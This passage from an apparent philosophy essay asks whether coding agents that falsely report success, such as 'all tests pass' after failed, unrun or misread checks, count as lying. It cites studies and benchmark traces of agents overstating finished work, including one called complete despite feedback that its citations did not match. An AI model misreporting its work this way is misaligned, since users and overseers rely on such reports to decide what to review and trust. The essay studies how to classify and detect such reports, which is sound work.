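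The definition also requires the speaker to believe that the addressee is a person, so nobody can lie to a robot. A false report that only another coding agent will read would not be a lie, unless the writer meant it to reach a person through that agent. In our cases, the report goes to a user.

### Must a liar believe the statement is false?

Other definitions are wider. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends the philosophy of lying to researchers who look for deception inside AI systems. It describes a liar as someone who makes a false statement without believing it. Thomas Carson also accepts this weaker condition. Seana Shiffrin thinks that people lie when they assert something without qualification but have no opinion about it.

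Suppose a mechanic tells a customer that her brakes are fine, though he hasn't looked at them and has no idea whether they are. He doesn't believe they are faulty, so he isn't lying on the traditional definition, but he is according to Carson and Shiffrin. The choice of definition matters in the quick case, where the model may have had no opinion about its test. But the mechanic knows that he hasn't looked, whereas the model may never have considered the question, and it is hard to call that agnosticism.

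Philosophers also disagree about whether a liar has to intend to deceive. Carson imagines a student who has cheated on an exam and denies it to a dean who never punishes anyone without a confession. The student doesn't care whether the dean believes him. Carson thinks the student still lies, because he doesn't believe his denial but warrants it, which means he openly or implicitly promises that it is true. Carson's definition of lying therefore requires a warrant instead of an intention to deceive.

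This makes it easier to accuse a coding agent of lying. An agent's intentions are hard to establish, especially if it would admit the failure to anyone who asked, but a report on finished work normally carries a guarantee that it is true. Whether it does depends on how people treat such reports. Carson thinks that two cynical negotiators who each know the other misstates his limits aren't lying, because neither is guaranteeing the truth of what he says. If users came to read "all tests pass" as a customary closing phrase, an agent that wrote it would guarantee nothing either. For now, users do rely on such phrases. According to Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, developers use agents' reports to decide what to review, accept or investigate further.

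### Must the belief be occurrent?

*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* describes Ben, who keeps driving towards a closed bridge even though he would sincerely tell anyone who asked that he was taking another route. Suppose he absent-mindedly tells a passenger, "We'll be over the bridge in five minutes." He isn't lying, because he has forgotten about the closure. He learned of it days ago, but this had no influence on what he told her.

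By contrast, suppose a car dealer knows that one of his cars has been in a crash and decides to tell buyers that it hasn't. After a month he says this from habit, without thinking about the crash, but he is still lying.

Ben and the dealer both have information that contradicts what they say, and neither is thinking about it. But the dealer's belief still explains why he makes the claim, and it leads him to avoid mentioning the repairs. A lie therefore seems to require an occurrent belief in Bartlett's sense, meaning one that is active when the speaker makes the statement, whether or not it is conscious.

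Some philosophers do think consciousness matters. Stokke's *Lying and Insincerity* makes insincerity depend on the speaker's conscious attitudes, not on deeper motives. Krstic's *Lying by Asserting What You Believe is True* (2025) goes further and separates belief from judgment. A man with a delusion may believe that he is Hitler and also judge that he can't be, since Hitler is dead. Krstic thinks the man could lie by asserting what he believes, because he judges it to be false.

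Unnsteinsson (2023), in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, argues that a remark's sincerity can also depend on unconscious beliefs. In his example, a speaker is convinced that her friend Peg should get a golden bathtub for her birthday, but would be ashamed to admit it. She says "A golden bathtub would be nice" and thinks she is only suggesting an idea. On his account, her remark expresses the firm belief, and its sincerity depends on that belief. The belief is active because it is ready to influence what she says and does, although she wouldn't attribute it to herself.

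The quick case may be almost the reverse of this. The model would readily say that its test fails, but perhaps nothing in it was ready to influence the report. If so, neither Stokke nor Unnsteinsson has grounds to call the report insincere. One could still call it insincere based on readiness alone. *The Trouble with Being Sincere* (2020) mentions a proposal on which speakers are insincere if they don't assent to what they assert, and the model would not assent to "the test passes" if asked. But if readiness to dissent were enough, Ben would be insincere too.

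Definitions of lying seldom specify when the speaker must have the belief, and Freitag (2024), in *Lying and self-defeating prophecies*, deliberately leaves the question open. He mentions a speaker who is in a position to know that her statement is false but doesn't believe it is, because she hasn't drawn that conclusion from what she knows. The quick case could fit this description, and on the usual definition such a speaker isn't lying.

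Freitag himself proposes that a liar need only disbelieve her statement on the condition that she makes it. In his example, a woman predicts that certain lottery numbers will lose, knowing that an enemy will rig the draw to prove her wrong if she says so. The agent isn't a liar by this standard either. It would predict failure if someone asked about the test, but reporting success doesn't lead it to that prediction.

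### "The code works", "I ran the tests" and "this should work"

Whether "the code works" is a lie depends on what the agent believed about the code, so the answer can differ between the four views of belief. "I ran the tests and they passed" is a statement about what the agent did and saw. Suppose an agent runs its test, sees it fail, decides that the test is badly written, and reports that it passed. The agent may believe that its code works, or have no opinion about the code, and still be lying about the test.

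Evidence for such a lie is also easier to get, because the transcript contains the agent's commands and their results. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tries to detect statements that a model believes to be false, separates cases that the transcript alone can settle from cases that depend on the model's internal state. If an agent reports that a run passed just after seeing it fail, the case is of the first kind.

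Whether a false report is a lie is less clear when the agent ran nothing. The transcript then contains no failed run, and usually no statement that the agent skipped the tests. To realise that "I ran the tests" is false, the agent has to notice that a command is missing, perhaps from a session many hours long. People make similar mistakes when they say they locked the front door because they always do. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) checks agents' final messages against their command logs and counts claims of passing tests where no test ran. This method can identify false statements without a theory of belief, but we need further evidence to call them lies.

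An agent can also misread a check it did run. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent kept only one line of output from a code checker: 236 files checked, no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean", but the checker can print that line even when it finds errors, and a later run found one.

The agents in our four cases say that the test passes, without saying that they ran it. Most users would assume that they did. If that assumption were the only false thing about the report, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would call the report misleading, not a lie. In its example, Mary's boyfriend asks if she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him last night. A coding agent misleads similarly in a trace that *DecepEval* (2026) induced for its benchmark.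 The agent noted that its implementation was incomplete and that it had changed no files, then reported "All tests passing", which was true of the tests it could see.

"This should work" is a weaker claim than "this works". Unnsteinsson distinguishes asserting something from merely suggesting that there is some reason to believe it, and people can often use the same words for either. "This should work" would have been a lie in the case where the model had predicted that its code would fail, but an accurate statement of what it expected in the case where it hadn't worked that out. Even with "should", a claim can be stronger than the evidence supports. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a plugin for 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that it "should start normally", but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

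### False success reports on record

In a random sample of 435 work reports, Yang and colleagues found that 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. They separately classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user's challenge. About 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved, and 13 per cent misdescribed something the agent had done or observed. These figures don't measure lying, because a claim can be unfaithful in Yang and colleagues' sense whatever the agent believed. An agent that withdrew a claim may have discovered its mistake only after the challenge.

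*AgentSWE* (2026), an evaluation in which coding agents build other agents, includes two reports that differ in how much they look like lies. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both development cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. The model may have assumed that its last changes were harmless, which would make the report careless but honest. Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, and said that all citations resolved, although one round earlier it had received feedback that there were no matching citations. That feedback was in the record it had to work from, so its report looks more like a lie.

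Even that isn't conclusive, because models sometimes contradict their records in ways that make them look worse. In the same evaluation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It had no obvious reason to hide this success. The mistake looks like confusion, which could also explain some of the reports that make the agent look better.

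Evaluators can also make the opposite error and mistake an honest report for a lie. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small model worked on coding tasks that were impossible because of a contradiction in the tests. When the paper judged the runs by the model's actions alone, it counted nine as false claims of success. But in all nine, the model had edited the contradictory test and said so in its report.

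### Verdicts on the four cases

The table applies the traditional definition of lying to the report that the code works. Except in the last column, the agent is assumed to have intended the user to believe its report.

| Case | Representationalist | Dispositionalist | Audi | Interpretationist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed | Lie | Lie | Lie | Lie, if a motive fits |
| Quick | Not a lie, unless an active prediction is found | In between | Not a lie, unless it had already predicted failure | Not a lie |
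| Unstable | Not a lie | Not a lie | Not a lie | Perhaps no fact |
| Costly | Not a lie | Not a lie | Not a lie | Not a lie |

On all four views, the model in the computed case believed that its code fails if it still accepted its written prediction and was ready to act on it. An interpretationist also has to find a motive for deceiving the user. If she can't find one, she should treat the report as a malfunction.

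The theories disagree about the quick case. For a representationalist or Audi, the verdict depends on whether the model had predicted the failure before anyone asked, while an interpretationist thinks the model probably hadn't noticed the fault. Freitag raises the possibility that lies come in degrees, depending on how strongly the speaker disbelieves the statement. A dispositionalist, who thinks the model partly believed that its code fails, could therefore call this report a lie to some small degree. But the partial belief had no visible effect on the report, which makes the model more like Ben than like the car dealer.

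In the unstable case, none of the views implies that the model has a settled belief that the code fails. In the case where the failure takes a lot of work to find, the model expected its test to pass and said so.

The wider definition, on which not believing what one says is enough for a lie, changes some of these verdicts. A representationalist or Audi would then have to call the report a lie in the quick and unstable cases if the model had no opinion about the test and made an unqualified assertion. The verdict on the costly case stays the same, since the model had written that a limit of 100 should be ample. So the wider definition may count a model as lying when it could have seen its fault at once, but not when it couldn't have.

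### When the verdict depends on what happens later

Suppose that an hour after its report, the agent needs the median of six response times. If it calls `median`, we have good reason to think it believed the function worked. If it writes new code to average the two middle numbers and leaves the old function unchanged, we may suspect that it had known about the fault and lied, even though the report and everything before it could be exactly the same in both cases.

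On the other three views, such later conduct is only evidence of what the agent believed when it wrote the report. For an interpretationist, it also helps determine what the agent believed, because an agent's beliefs are whatever makes the best sense of its behaviour over time, including what it does later. On this view, nobody can settle whether the agent lied by examining only the moment when it wrote "the test passes".

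An agent's later conduct can be evidence that its false report wasn't a lie, as in one session that Yang and colleagues describe. The user had asked the agent to update a pull request, which is a proposal to add changes to a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but the pull request hadn't changed. When the user questioned this, the agent looked up where the pull request got its code, uploaded again without effect, and eventually found that it had been using the wrong copy of the project. If it had known this when it wrote "Done", it would probably have gone straight to the right copy. Its search makes most sense if it had believed the work was finished.

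When we infer an agent's earlier beliefs from its later behavior, we have to leave out behavior that new information explains. If the user writes "this breaks on four numbers" and the agent then avoids `median`, we learn nothing about what it believed before. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues judge whether a claim was accurate, they use a later check only if it concerns the same thing in the same state, allowing for any changes since the report.

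A further difficulty is that what a language model does next can depend on chance. Suppose we copy the session at the moment of the report and let both copies continue. One calls `median`, and the other writes a replacement. If belief depended on what each copy did next, one would have lied and the other would have made an honest mistake, even though they were identical when they reported success.

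An interpretationist can avoid this result by considering everything the agent was likely to do. If 95 of 100 copies later use `median` for lists of even length, the best interpretation of all 100, including the five that happened to do something else, is that the agent thought it worked. If only half the copies use it that way, their conduct doesn't favour either reading.

When two readings remain equally good after all this, there is no fact about whether the model lied, and an evaluator would be wrong to classify the report as either a lie or an honest mistake. She could still record that the report was false and that the model made it without running the test.

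Critics may object that this makes the charge of lying depend on the interpreter. The company that sells the agent and a customer whose software broke could read the same transcripts and reach opposite verdicts, but we don't normally think that whether someone lied to us depends on who reads the transcripts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that changes of context easily alter what a language model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part, which strengthens the objection. One interpreter might therefore see a lie where another sees a model playing a contractor who always reports good news.

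Interpretationists can reply that the best interpretation doesn't depend on anyone's preference. The company's reading and the customer's lead to different predictions, for example about whether the agent will keep using `median`, and anyone can test these predictions by running copies of the session.

This answers most of the objection, but the interpreter still has to decide how much irrationality to accept before she rejects a reading. If she follows Dennett and first supposes that the agent lacked some information, she will tend to conclude that it didn't lie, since a pointless lie nearly always looks less rational than a mistake. An evaluator should therefore choose her standards in advance, publish them and apply them to every model. If another reasonable set of standards would reverse a verdict, she should treat the case as undecided.

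### Unfounded, indifferent and evasive reports

By most of these verdicts, the agent didn't lie in either the quick or the slow case. But it still told the user something false about code that it could have tested in a fraction of a second.

The most obvious fault in both cases is that the agent asserted something without adequate grounds. Normally, you say that a test passes because you have run it. In the quick case, the agent had only a plan for the function, and in the slow case it had only the thought that 97 is a small number. These might justify saying "this should work", but not "the test passes". Predicting the result for 97 takes a hundred lines of arithmetic, but that doesn't excuse the agent, because it didn't have to predict the result.

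In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), the agent's own last check had passed in 59 per cent of ten models' failed attempts. An agent that reports success after such a check may be mistaken, and its tests may be too easy, but it has a reason for its report.

Harry Frankfurt described a different fault in his essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. We could look for this indifference by changing the code and seeing whether the report changes too. Suppose that in 97 of 100 sessions with the faulty `median`, an agent reports that the test passes, and that it reports the same in 97 of 100 sessions with a correct version. In the quick case, the model can tell the two versions apart as soon as someone asks, so indifference would explain why it didn't use that ability in its reports.

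The same figures for the Collatz function would be much weaker evidence of indifference. A model that can't tell at a glance whether a limit of 100 is high enough would report success for both versions, even if it cared a great deal about being right.

Frankfurt's bullshitter also has an aim, such as making a good impression, and we can't be sure that the agent does. *Why do models task game* asks whether models that falsely claim to have finished a task are following a crude heuristic or trying, mistakenly, to do what the user wants. A crude heuristic could produce the same 97 reports even if the model had no attitude to the truth. Training might encourage such a heuristic. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding claims of success without checking them may teach models to make more of them. They cite an AI system that learned to add assurances of success to the tool outputs it was predicting.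 A judge gave it higher scores, though its predictions were no more accurate.

Avoiding a check is a third fault, and it requires some suspicion about what the check would reveal. A man selling his house may refuse to have it surveyed so that he can go on saying he knows of no damp. What he says is true, but he is to blame for not knowing more. Neither the quick case nor the costly case gives us reason to think the agent skipped its test to avoid the result. In the quick case, it expressed no doubt about the function in its reasoning. In the costly case, it thought the limit was ample, so it had no reason to fear the result of a run. We would have better evidence of avoidance if it had noted in its reasoning that a run might contradict the report.

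An agent that avoided the test for this reason would be closer to lying than one that forgot it. Suppose the agent is 60 per cent sure that the test would fail, skips it and reports that the test passes. This may not be a lie on the traditional definition, because the agent doesn't quite believe that its statement is false. Carson's definition also covers statements that the speaker thinks are probably false, so the agent is lying on his definition.
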